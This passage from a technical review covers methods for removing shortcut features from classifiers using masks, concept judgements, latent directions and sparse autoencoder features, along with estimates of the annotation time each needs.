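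Ordinary retraining can bring in a similar shortcut, because the shortcut still predicts the labels in the training data. Post-hoc CBM's strongest concepts for waterbirds included "beach", "harbor" and "lake" before correction, and "water" after removal and retraining. For landbirds, "bamboo" replaced "forest" and "tree". Such substitutions were impossible in the Hoeffding study, which retrained only on approved bird concepts. Approving concepts is therefore safer than banning them when the list contains many versions of the same shortcut.

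#### From judged concepts to approximate group labels

CBDebug, Enouen and Galhotra's own retraining method, uses the removed concepts to find exceptions to the shortcut. It records their scores $v_i$ for each training picture $i$ with label $y_i$. A small classifier then learns to tell these real pairs from pairs with shuffled labels. If $\eta(y_i,v_i)$ is its estimated probability that a pair comes from the shuffled set, the picture's weight in retraining is

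$$u_i=\frac{\eta(y_i,v_i)}{1-\eta(y_i,v_i)}.$$

A waterbird on land is rare in the real data but common after shuffling, so it gets a high weight. With one participant's choices, the average weight was 7.1 for waterbirds on land and 0.6 for waterbirds on water. CBDebug also adds removed concepts to low-weight pictures, for example by blending an image of bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water. This helps when the data has few real exceptions, such as waterbirds on land.

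The judgements thus act as approximate group labels. On Waterbirds with PIP-Net, CBDebug reached 79.4%, compared with 75.4% for the better of two methods that guess the exceptions without human help. On MetaShift the difference was only 1.3 points. With Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, results varied widely (CBDebug's standard deviation was 16 points), and reweighting without blending did slightly better, at 55.6%.

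Enouen and Galhotra also had GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, judge each phrase in Post-hoc CBM instead of the students. Worst-group accuracy after CBDebug was 58.3% on Waterbirds and 87.5% on MetaShift, similar to the results with human judgements. On CelebA it rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. On a version of the ISIC skin photographs, AUC rose from 0.39 to 0.58, which is still close to chance.

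### Penalising a direction in latent space

An ordinary network has no list of named concepts, but a shortcut may still correspond to a direction in the activations of one of its layers. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, estimate this direction from pictures with and without the shortcut. If $a(x)$ is the layer's activation and $t$ is 1 for pictures with the shortcut and 0 for the others, the direction is

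$$h=\sum_{(x,t)}\big(a(x)-\bar a\big)\big(t-\bar t\big),$$

where bars denote averages. Their method, RR-ClArC, then freezes the network up to that layer and fine-tunes the rest, $\tilde f$, with the additional loss

$$L_{\text{RR}}(x)=\big(\nabla_a\tilde f(a(x))\cdot h\big)^2 .$$

This method uses Ross and colleagues' penalty but replaces the mask with a direction. It needs a sample of pictures labelled for whether they contain the shortcut, but no outlines. The direction can also represent a shortcut that covers the whole image.

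Dreyer and colleagues added three shortcuts to the training data and also used one that occurs naturally in CelebA, where people with visible collars are rarely blond. The table shows the accuracy of VGG-16, a standard image network, on clean test pictures and on pictures with the shortcut.

| Shortcut and task | Clean, labels only | Clean, RR-ClArC | With shortcut, labels only | With shortcut, input-gradient penalty | With shortcut, RR-ClArC |
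|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra brightness, age from hand X-rays | 78.8% | 78.8% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 77.7% |
| Hidden bit pattern, skin lesions | 76.2% | 74.3% | 34.9% | 42.8% | 57.0% |
| Timestamp, ImageNet | 68.7% | 68.5% | 43.5% | 49.6% | 62.6% |
| Collar, hair colour | 93.7% | 93.6% | 82.8% | 91.2% | 92.6% |

The input-gradient penalty had no effect on the brightness shortcut, where the mask covered the entire image, while RR-ClArC recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. RR-ClArC also did better on the timestamp, which a mask can cover exactly. Across three networks and four datasets, it had the highest or joint highest accuracy on images with the shortcut, though it sometimes lowered clean accuracy, by up to 5.5 points. It lengthened VGG-16's training by about 20%, compared with 73% for the input-gradient penalty.

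One alternative in the comparison suppresses the direction at test time without retraining the network to compensate. In another network, EfficientNet-B0, this lowered accuracy on clean skin photographs from 84.2% to 19.7%. Deletion without retraining can therefore be as harmful in latent space as in a bottleneck.

The penalty also depends on an accurate direction. In the two-feature model, the correct direction is $(0,1)$ and the penalty is $w_2^2$. If the estimate is $(0.8,0.6)$ instead, the penalty is $(0.8w_1+0.6w_2)^2$. With $w_1=1$, this penalty reaches zero at $w_2=-1.33$, so the model would learn to treat water as evidence against a waterbird. This estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the correct direction. For VGG-16, Dreyer and colleagues measured similarities below 0.6 for directions from support vector machines and other regression methods, and above 0.9 for the formula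 above. Corrections with the better-aligned directions were also more accurate, although in a large layer much of the error may fall on directions that matter little.

In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) do without the judgement by adding noise to each latent dimension in proportion to its correlation with the label, hypothesising that shortcuts correlate more strongly than real evidence. They show that for small noise this approximates a gradient penalty weighted by the squared correlation, plus a term for curvature. If water had a correlation of 0.95 and plumage 0.90, the weights would be 0.90 and 0.81, so the penalty would barely distinguish them, though a person who knew what the dimensions meant could tell them apart.

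### Judging features inside a language model

Dreyer and colleagues' method requires someone to know about the shortcut before looking for its direction. A sparse autoencoder can propose directions without that knowledge. It is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\epsilon(x).$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction, $f_i(x)$ is its strength in this input, $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

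Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use such features in a method called SHIFT. The task was to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a method like group DRO had no exceptions to use. The researchers trained a classifier on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and used gradients to estimate how much its predictions would change if each feature were set to zero. They found 67 influential features and read texts that activated each one. They judged 55 irrelevant to the task, including some that promote female-associated language, and set them to zero.

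The test data contained equal numbers of men and women in each profession, so the predictions of a classifier that did not use gender would match gender 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Agreement with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck on the same model | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
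| 55 features removed by measured effect on gender prediction | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining came within 3 points of a classifier trained on balanced data. Selecting features by human judgement also gave better worst-group accuracy than using gender labels to rank them by effect. However, the researchers knew that gender was the shortcut, which makes the features easier to judge than they would be in practice.

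Retraining on the same biased biographies did not bring the shortcut back, unlike in Post-hoc CBM. This is probably because removal had already brought agreement with gender close to chance, leaving little of the shortcut to relearn. Retraining on biased data seems safe only after the shortcut has been almost completely removed.

#### Later tests and related methods

Two papers from 2024 repeated parts of this experiment. *Decoding Dark Matter* used autoencoders specialised for a narrower kind of text and reached 88.5% on the worst group without retraining, compared with 76.0% for a general autoencoder. It chose features by their measured effect on the balanced data, so it tests the autoencoders but not human judgement. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* used a language model as the judge and found that removing features also improved a classifier built on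 Gemma-2-2B, a much larger model. Scores with and without the judge's filter correlated at 0.81. The judge may have had little to add because the initial selection already used information about the shortcut.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, blocks unwanted concepts during fine-tuning instead of deleting them from a finished classifier. The label loss then cannot reward the model for using them. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, mention gender bias as one of its targets and apply a related method to hospital notes. Their task is to predict death within 30 days of discharge, and the suspected shortcuts are templates, separators and standard phrases. A language model labels the autoencoder's features, and training subtracts those it considers artifacts:

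$$\tilde h=h-\sum_{j\in\text{artifacts}}z_j\,v_j,$$

where $h$ is the original activation and $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$. The method improved on ordinary fine-tuning, but the test notes came from the same hospital database as the training notes, so the gain is not direct evidence of robustness to a shift. To audit the trained model, Mu and Chen also use gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. On 30 held-out notes, these estimates ranked the features almost exactly as removing them one at a time did (a rank correlation of 0.98).

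Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, place concept ablation fine-tuning in a wider family of methods for chat models. They planted traits such as overconfidence in 5% of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B and tested four ways to stop the model from learning them. Activation steering, which adds the unwanted concept to the activations during training so that the model has less reason to learn it, usually reduced the trait substantially. So did prompting for the trait during training and penalizing it in the reward. Removing individual words from the data was less reliable for diffuse traits. These experiments test related methods on known, planted traits and do not replicate Casademunt and colleagues' results.

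### Missing, mixed and misjudged concepts

A person can remove a shortcut only if it is among the available concepts. Enouen and Galhotra added likely background phrases to Post-hoc CBM's concept list, which made the shortcut easy to find. Sparse autoencoders find features automatically, but Marks and colleagues' autoencoders left 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Mu and Chen keep the unexplained part of the activations to preserve clinical information, which also preserves any artifact in it.

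Evidence can also be spread over many features. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight features of an aircraft classifier one at a time, and no prediction changed. A reviewer relying on such tests might conclude that none of the features mattered, even if together they carried a shortcut.

The opposite problem arises when a feature mixes the shortcut with real evidence, because removing the feature removes both. The timestamp on ImageNet pictures is irrelevant to recognising a tench, a kind of fish, but similar features help to recognise a digital clock. Methods that suppressed the timestamp direction for every class lowered accuracy on clocks and related classes. Dreyer and colleagues avoided this by penalising the gradient only for the tench class. CBDebug cannot limit a correction to one class, because it treats a concept as irrelevant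 to the whole task. The ban on grey in CLEVR-Hans had the same limitation and harmed other classes.

A wrong judgement about a concept matters more than a wrong mask, because it affects every picture instead of just one. Pairs of students agreed on 97.9% of PIP-Net's patches for Waterbirds and 82.4% for MetaShift, but on 51.4% and 44.8% of Post-hoc CBM's phrases. CBDebug still improved average results, perhaps because several phrases describe the same background and marking some of them is enough to identify the exceptions.

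An automated judge applies its instructions consistently, even where they are wrong. Enouen and Galhotra's prompt defines a spurious concept as one that is not a physical attribute of the object and may correlate with the label through dataset bias. That definition works for lakes and forests, but a judge following it would accept "grey" for the large cube in CLEVR-Hans, because colour is a physical attribute of the cube.

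## What the annotations cost and how many are needed

If a method needs $n$ annotations of $t$ seconds each, the work takes $tn/3600$ hours, and $n$ depends on how much of the dataset each annotation covers. A mask covers one picture, so $n$ is the number of annotated pictures. For a table of concepts for each class, $n$ is the number of classes times the number of concepts, however many pictures there are. A judgement about a concept can also serve as a rule for the whole dataset, in which case $n$ is 1.

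### Seconds per annotation

Most of the measured times for images come from research on locating and outlining objects. Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues (2016), in *What's the Point*, count one second for answering whether a picture contains a given kind of object. Their annotators took a median of 2.4 seconds to click on an object. Drawing a box in the traditional way, with a quality check, takes about 35 seconds. Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2017) reduced this to 7 seconds in *Extreme Clicking for Efficient Object Annotation* by asking annotators to click on the object's highest, lowest, leftmost and rightmost points. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) report in *Microsoft COCO* that outlining 1,000 objects took 22 hours of work, or 79 seconds per object.

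For text, the extra time measured varies between studies. Zaidan and colleagues' annotators took about twice as long per film review when they also highlighted passages. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016), crowd workers judged whether web pages were relevant to a search query and supported each judgement with an excerpt. Once the workers had some experience, the excerpt added almost no time. Both tasks require reading the text anyway, but providing one excerpt is less work than marking many passages in a long review.

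| Annotation | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no label, such as a group label | 1 second | Bearman and colleagues |
| Click on the object | 2.4 seconds | Bearman and colleagues |
| Box from four clicks | 7 seconds | Papadopoulos and colleagues |
| Box drawn in the traditional way | 35 seconds | Papadopoulos and colleagues |
| Outline of one object | 79 seconds | Lin and colleagues |
| List of 112 attributes | About 112 seconds | Estimate, at one second per answer |
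| Highlights in a film review | About as long again as the label | Zaidan and colleagues |
| Excerpt supporting a relevance judgement | Almost no extra time | McDonnell and colleagues |

The attribute figure is the least certain. One second is enough to see that a picture contains a cat, but bird attributes can be harder to judge. Koh and colleagues mention that some crowd workers called a species' belly red and others called it rufous, a reddish brown. An annotator could instead answer one multiple-choice question for each of the 28 groups of attributes, which would also take 112 seconds at four seconds per question. The image times are also for everyday objects, and a radiologist outlining a faint lesion would probably need longer.

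Drawing one outline takes as long as giving 79 yes-or-no labels, and highlighting 1,600 film reviews takes about as long as labelling 3,200. The extra labels could improve accuracy on familiar data more, but they help much less against a shortcut because few of them would contradict it. Of 79 additional pictures drawn like the Waterbirds training set, about one would show a waterbird on land.

### How many pictures need a mask

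Ross and colleagues varied the number of masks in their experiment with five-by-five images, where a penalty on the corners made the network learn the top-row rule. Learning the rule took about 1,000 masks, or 5% of the dataset. When every training batch contained some annotated images, 50 masks were enough, or 0.2%.

Much of the difference arises because few batches contain masks. If 50 images in 25,000 have masks, a random batch of 256, the size used here, contains 0.5 of them on average, and about 60% of batches contain none. In those training steps only the label loss applies, and it favours the corner rule. A team with few masks can therefore make them more effective by repeating the annotated images in every batch, without annotating more. But all the masks in this experiment marked the same four corners, so all 50 gave the same information. A shortcut whose position varies between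 images would probably need more masks.

Masks can also change how many labelled examples the network needs. In a second experiment on the same images, Ross and colleagues penalised every pixel except the corners. The network then reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. These masks favoured the rule that the network would have learned anyway. When the masks instead ruled out the corners, accuracy was lower than without masks until the training set was large enough. The top-row rule is harder to learn, possibly because three different colours can be arranged in 24 ways and four matching corners in only four. Using masks to rule out an easy shortcut may therefore require more labelled data as well as annotation time.

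#### Boxes on 1% of the pictures

For photographs, the best evidence on small numbers of annotations comes from *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023), which used boxes instead of outlines. Its Energy loss raises the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box. On PASCAL VOC, with boxes on 25 pictures (1% of the training set), this share rose by up to 23 percentage points, while F1 fell by 0.3. Boxes on 10% of the pictures did about as well as boxes on all of them.

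These results are about heat maps, but Rao and colleagues also tested classification accuracy on Waterbirds-100, where every training bird is in its usual habitat. With boxes on a random 1% of the training pictures, the Energy loss raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 56.1%. A loss that pulls the map towards uniform attribution inside the box raised it to 51.1%. That 1% is about 48 pictures, so the boxes would take between 6 and 28 minutes to draw. A 13-point gain is good for so little work, although the network still misclassified more than two in five waterbirds on land.

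The same 48 boxes also raised worst-group accuracy from 56.6% to 62.8% when the task was to recognise the background and the region outside the box counted as relevant. This is evidence that the content of the boxes mattered, since a general regularising effect would be less likely to help with both tasks.

#### Fewer masks or less weight decay

Ghitu and colleagues conclude that masks on 20% of the training examples are enough for their method, which penalises the largest gradient near each example. Cert-R4, the version with a provable bound, reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.7% on Decoy MNIST, against 85.4% for the ordinary gradient penalty and 22.4% for training on labels alone. On the plant pictures, the figures were 82.3%, 64.8% and 52.5%, respectively.

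Ghitu and colleagues then varied the share of Decoy MNIST examples with masks while keeping the number of examples fixed. Cert-R4 was unaffected until no masks were left. The gradient penalty and IBP-Ex lost accuracy quickly as masks became scarcer. However, the team also reduced weight decay in proportion to the share of masks, so the missing masks may not have caused the decline.

They chose this design because, in an earlier trial that left weight decay unchanged, the accuracy of every method using weight decay hardly varied with the number of masks. They suspected that weight decay had been limiting these methods' use of the decoy more than the masks had, or was at least necessary for the results. Their baseline, trained on labels alone, used no regularisation, so weight decay could also account for part of the ordinary gradient penalty's 63-point gain over that baseline.

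This fits Heo and colleagues' theorem, in which a zero gradient at the training points restrains the model only if the function is smooth. It also means that a study can make a few masks seem sufficient when another setting is keeping accuracy up. A control with the same weight decay and no masks would settle whether the masks are responsible.

Cert-R4 avoids this problem on Decoy MNIST because it used no weight decay there. But its accuracy dropped rapidly when Ghitu and colleagues changed the number of layers, and its bounds are too loose for large networks such as ResNet-18 and BERT. For those networks, they used random or gradient-based searches. In one test, they added "spielberg" to every positive training review and "jonah" to every negative one, then assigned the names at random in the test reviews. BERT's worst-group accuracy was 0.1% with labels alone and 83.0% with the gradient-based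 search. The annotation was a list of suspect words for the whole dataset, so more reviews would not have required more annotation.

### Which errors in a mask matter

Ghitu and colleagues also deliberately damaged their masks, which mark the irrelevant region, such as the grey square. Enlarging the masks did the most harm and shrinking them the least. Shifting them slightly or moving them far away also lowered accuracy, particularly on skin images with large decoys. They advise focusing on the quality of masks rather than their number.

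Rao and colleagues enlarged their boxes by up to 50% and found that the Energy loss was almost unaffected. This is compatible with Ghitu and colleagues' result, because the boxes mark the relevant region. Enlarging a box exempts some background from the penalty, whereas enlarging one of Ghitu and colleagues' masks penalises part of the object. In both studies, penalising too small an area did little harm. Friedrich and colleagues found something similar with the input-gradient penalty, where masks over half of the decoy square worked almost as well as full ones.

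An annotator who is unsure about the edge of an object should therefore include the doubtful pixels. A loose box does this quickly, so following the advice to prefer quality does not require outlines. An annotator could draw 11 four-click boxes in the time one outline takes. But the loss function has to suit the boxes. Rao and colleagues' alternative loss, which encourages uniform attribution inside the box, performed steadily worse as the boxes grew. They measured these effects on heat maps, so the advantage of loose boxes under a distribution shift is still an inference.

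### What the concept labels add up to

Koh and colleagues found that concept labels can replace many training examples. A sequential bottleneck trained on about 25% of a knee X-ray dataset (about 5,300 of 21,340 training images) predicted arthritis severity as well as a standard network trained on the full set.

Each of those X-rays came with ten concept grades for properties such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The bottleneck thus used about 5,300 severity labels and 53,000 concept grades, while the standard network used 21,340 severity labels. If $c$ is the cost of one concept grade relative to a severity label, the two cost the same when

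$$0.25\,(1+10c)=1,$$

which gives $c=0.3$. The bottleneck is the cheaper option only if a grade costs less than that. The radiologists had in fact assessed 18 concepts, and Koh and colleagues dropped eight because they were too rare to predict. With 18 grades per X-ray, the break-even cost falls to 0.17.

A grade probably takes less work than a severity label here. Two radiologists assessed the severity of every X-ray, and a third helped to settle some disagreements, but only one radiologist assessed most of the concepts. Someone who already has the X-ray open can also add a grade quickly. The radiologists skipped most concepts for patients with no clear arthritis in either knee. The dataset records the skipped concepts as zero, so the true number of grades is lower than 53,000. If X-rays are expensive or harmful to obtain, the bottleneck's advantage is larger than calculated here.

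There was no comparable saving on the bird photographs. The joint bottleneck was slightly more accurate than the standard network when data were scarce, but the independent and sequential bottlenecks were less accurate at every dataset size. Koh and colleagues measured all these savings on ordinary test data, so the savings are not evidence about shortcuts.

#### Counting the bird attributes

The bird dataset contains 312 attribute answers for each of 11,788 photographs, about 3.7 million in total. At one second each, collecting them would take over 1,000 hours. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and kept only attributes present in at least ten species. The bottleneck therefore learns from a table of 200 species by 112 attributes, with 22,400 entries.

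A person with a field guide could fill in this table directly, in about 6 hours at one second per entry or 31 hours at five seconds. Counting 112 labels per photograph therefore greatly overstates the work needed to produce the labels the model used. However, the table is weaker supervision than labels for each photograph, because it makes it easier for a model to predict body concepts from the head. Labeling each photograph reduces this problem but takes hundreds of hours.

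### A budget for 10,000 photographs

The measured times give the following budget for 10,000 photographs of 200 bird species, with one bird per photograph and species labels already in place.

| Supervision | Annotations | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Group label on every photograph, one shortcut | 10,000 | 2.8 |
| Four-click box on every photograph | 10,000 | 19 |
| Traditional box on every photograph | 10,000 | 97 |
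| Outline on every photograph | 10,000 | 219 |
| 112 attributes on every photograph | 1,120,000 | 311 |
| 112 attributes for every species | 22,400 | 6.2 |
| Box on 1% of the photographs | 100 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| One rule for the whole dataset | 1 | About 0.6, mostly inspection |

The estimate for the rule "never use the background concepts" assumes that a person spends ten seconds on each of 200 photographs and their heat maps before deciding what to exclude. Writing the rule takes negligible time by comparison.

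The rule takes this little work only if the model already has concepts the rule can refer to. Stammer and colleagues' ban on grey, for example, relied on a module trained on labels for every object's attributes. If a team has to label attributes on every photograph to build such a module, the first rule takes about 311 hours and later rules take almost no time. Using concepts from an existing vision-language model or features from a sparse autoencoder avoids most of that work, although both can be incomplete.

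Adding group labels for one known shortcut takes little time, but every further shortcut takes another 2.8 hours. After seven shortcuts, the total equals the time needed to draw four-click boxes, which cover all background shortcuts at once. Unlike boxes, group labels also require the data to contain exceptions to the shortcut.

The budget does not include the computation needed for the penalty. Rao and colleagues found that training was up to about twice as fast when they penalised attribution at a late layer instead of at the input, often with little loss in the quality of the attribution maps.

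### Masks and concepts from other models

A vision-language model can replace most of the human work. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) introduced one such method, GALS. For Waterbirds, a person writes two phrases, "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird". CLIP scores how well each phrase matches a training picture, and Grad-CAM maps which parts of the picture raise each score. The average of the two maps serves as a soft mask. Training then penalises the classifier's input gradient most strongly where the mask is weakest. The same phrases apply to the whole dataset, so the human work takes a few minutes.

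*Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification* (Yang, 2026) also starts from phrases but adds a list of likely background terms, and combines CLIP with a second image model to produce maps closer to outlines. Training aligns the classifier's class activation map with these maps. A class activation map shows how much each location in the last convolutional layer adds to a class's score. The classifier learns from labels alone before the alignment loss starts.

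Yang compared the two methods on Waterbirds, Waterbirds-100 and a set of photographs of five red-meat dishes with noisy training data. The comparison also includes automatic feature reweighting, which uses neither masks nor group labels and retrains the last layer with more weight on examples that an ordinary network predicts poorly. The figures are worst-group accuracies, and the groups for the meat dishes are the five classes.

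| Training | Waterbirds | Waterbirds-100 | Red meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.2% | 40.3% | 48.0% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 90.4% | 38.4% | 58.2% |
| GALS, best version | 76.0% | 57.2% | 57.0% |
| GALS's loss with Yang's maps | 70.4% | 40.9% | 57.4% |
| Yang's training with GALS's maps | 83.8% | 76.2% | 52.3% |
| Yang's training with Yang's maps | 87.1% | 84.8% | 60.9% |

When the training data contained some exceptions to the shortcut, reweighting did best without any masks. When there were no exceptions, reweighting was no better than ordinary training, while machine-made masks more than doubled worst-group accuracy.

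How the maps were used in training mattered more than their quality. Yang's better maps gave no benefit on Waterbirds-100 with GALS's gradient loss, while GALS's coarser maps reached 76.2% with Yang's training. Much of the effect of Yang's training depended on the order of the losses. Accuracy on Waterbirds-100 fell from 84.8% to 63.4% when Yang applied both losses from the start, and to 44.6% when alignment came first. A team that gets poor results from its masks should therefore try another training procedure before paying for better masks.

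These results are more favourable to attribution alignment than those from Dembinsky and colleagues' benchmark. Yang used a pretrained network, took the map from a late layer, and tuned each method over 50 trials. Any of these choices might explain the difference.

#### Errors that the classifier inherits

Yang tested the effect of bad maps by inverting 15% of them so that they marked the background as relevant. Accuracy on Waterbirds-100 fell only from 84.8% to 84.0%. But random inversion is a mild test, because the other 85% of the maps are still consistent with one another. A vision-language model is more likely to make the same mistake on many similar pictures, and Yang acknowledges that the classifier may then learn it.

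There is reason to expect such mistakes. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026) describe CLIP as vulnerable to spurious correlations, particularly to relying on backgrounds. In Yang's experiments, CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100 was only 43.8% without further training. Its maps are still useful because CLIP can find the bird in a picture even if it cannot tell a waterbird from a landbird without using the lake. A prompt such as "a photo of a waterbird" might therefore give a worse mask than "a photo of a bird", since the lake could contribute to the match.

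Petryk and colleagues show examples from the meat and bird datasets in which CLIP highlights the wrong region and their classifier then fails to ignore the distraction. They also expect problems with prompts that describe relations, such as a person in a blue shirt sitting next to a table. CLIP's maps have the same main limit as human masks, and would not help, for example, with classifying a person's age when age is correlated with race.

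On photographs that people had captioned with "man" or "woman", GALS raised the share of women classified correctly from 66.8% to 74.2% but lowered the share for men from 83.6% to 79.8%. The gap between the two groups therefore narrowed partly because the classifier became less accurate for men.

*LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) computes an attribution map for the classifier, groups the pixels with high positive scores into regions, and uses a vision-language model to identify which regions are spurious. This limits the review to regions the classifier already uses, so nobody has to outline every object. But a map of positive scores misses evidence that counts against a class. If the absence of water lowers the score for "waterbird", the regions under review may not show that dependence.

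Language models can also name concepts, but these can be shortcuts. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) studies attributes that belong to the background rather than the object. For each category, the researchers looked at five training pictures and their heat maps, consulted Wikipedia and ChatGPT, and judged whether each attribute belonged to the main object. For 200 species, this would mean inspecting 1,000 pictures, however large the training set is. Having a language model judge the concepts as well removes that work. In Enouen and Galhotra's experiments, a language model did about as well as students, but it can accept a shortcut that fits its instructions.

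### The cost of choosing the penalty's weight

Published annotation counts often leave out the data used to choose $\lambda$, the weight of the explanation loss. Dembinsky and colleagues chose it by accuracy on the shifted test, and Viviano and colleagues used validation X-rays with the shortcut reversed. Petryk and colleagues compared versions of GALS without using group labels, but their validation pictures showed each kind of bird equally often on land and water. Yang selected settings on a similarly balanced set. Researchers can use such a set to find which settings make the classifier ignore the background, even without using its group labels.

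Collecting a balanced validation set can take longer than making the masks it helps to tune. Suppose a team wants 1,000 validation pictures, including 250 of waterbirds on land, and draws them from new pictures with the same proportions as the Waterbirds training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of those pictures, so the team would have to look through about 21,000. At one second each, this takes 6 hours, twice as long as giving a group label to each of the 10,000 photographs in the budget. If the available data contain no waterbirds on land, the team cannot build the set. If the team can build it, last-layer retraining could use the same pictures directly, without any masks.

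Rao and colleagues did not have this advantage on Waterbirds-100. Their validation pictures had the same perfect link between bird and background as the training pictures, so tuning on them could not favor a classifier that ignored the background. This difference and the different number of masks make their 56.1% hard to compare with Yang's 84.8%.

Ross and colleagues' rule of raising $\lambda$ until the two losses are about equal needs no shifted data and adjusts to the number of masks. Their penalty is a sum over the annotated examples, so with masks on 1% of the data it is about a hundredth as large as with masks on all of it. The rule then makes $\lambda$ about 100 times larger, which gives each mask about 100 times as much influence. This makes errors in the masks more serious, which is another reason to check a small set of masks carefully.

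Ross and colleagues confirmed the rule only for their own penalty on simple data, where accuracy was highest when the losses were of similar size. The rule also does not cover how to set the weight decay, which Ghitu and colleagues found to be as critical as $\lambda$ on their skin pictures, or when alignment should begin.

Settings can also come from another dataset. For Decoy MNIST, Yang reused the settings tuned on Waterbirds-100 and used a tenth of the ordinary training data to choose when to stop training. Accuracy on the worst digit class was 95.8%, compared with zero for training on labels alone. This is one example with an easy shortcut, but it suggests a procedure for a team without shifted data. The team could paste an artificial patch into some training pictures, choose $\lambda$ by how well the classifier learns to ignore the patch, and keep that value for the real shortcut. The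 program that adds the patch can also generate its masks, so they take no annotation time.
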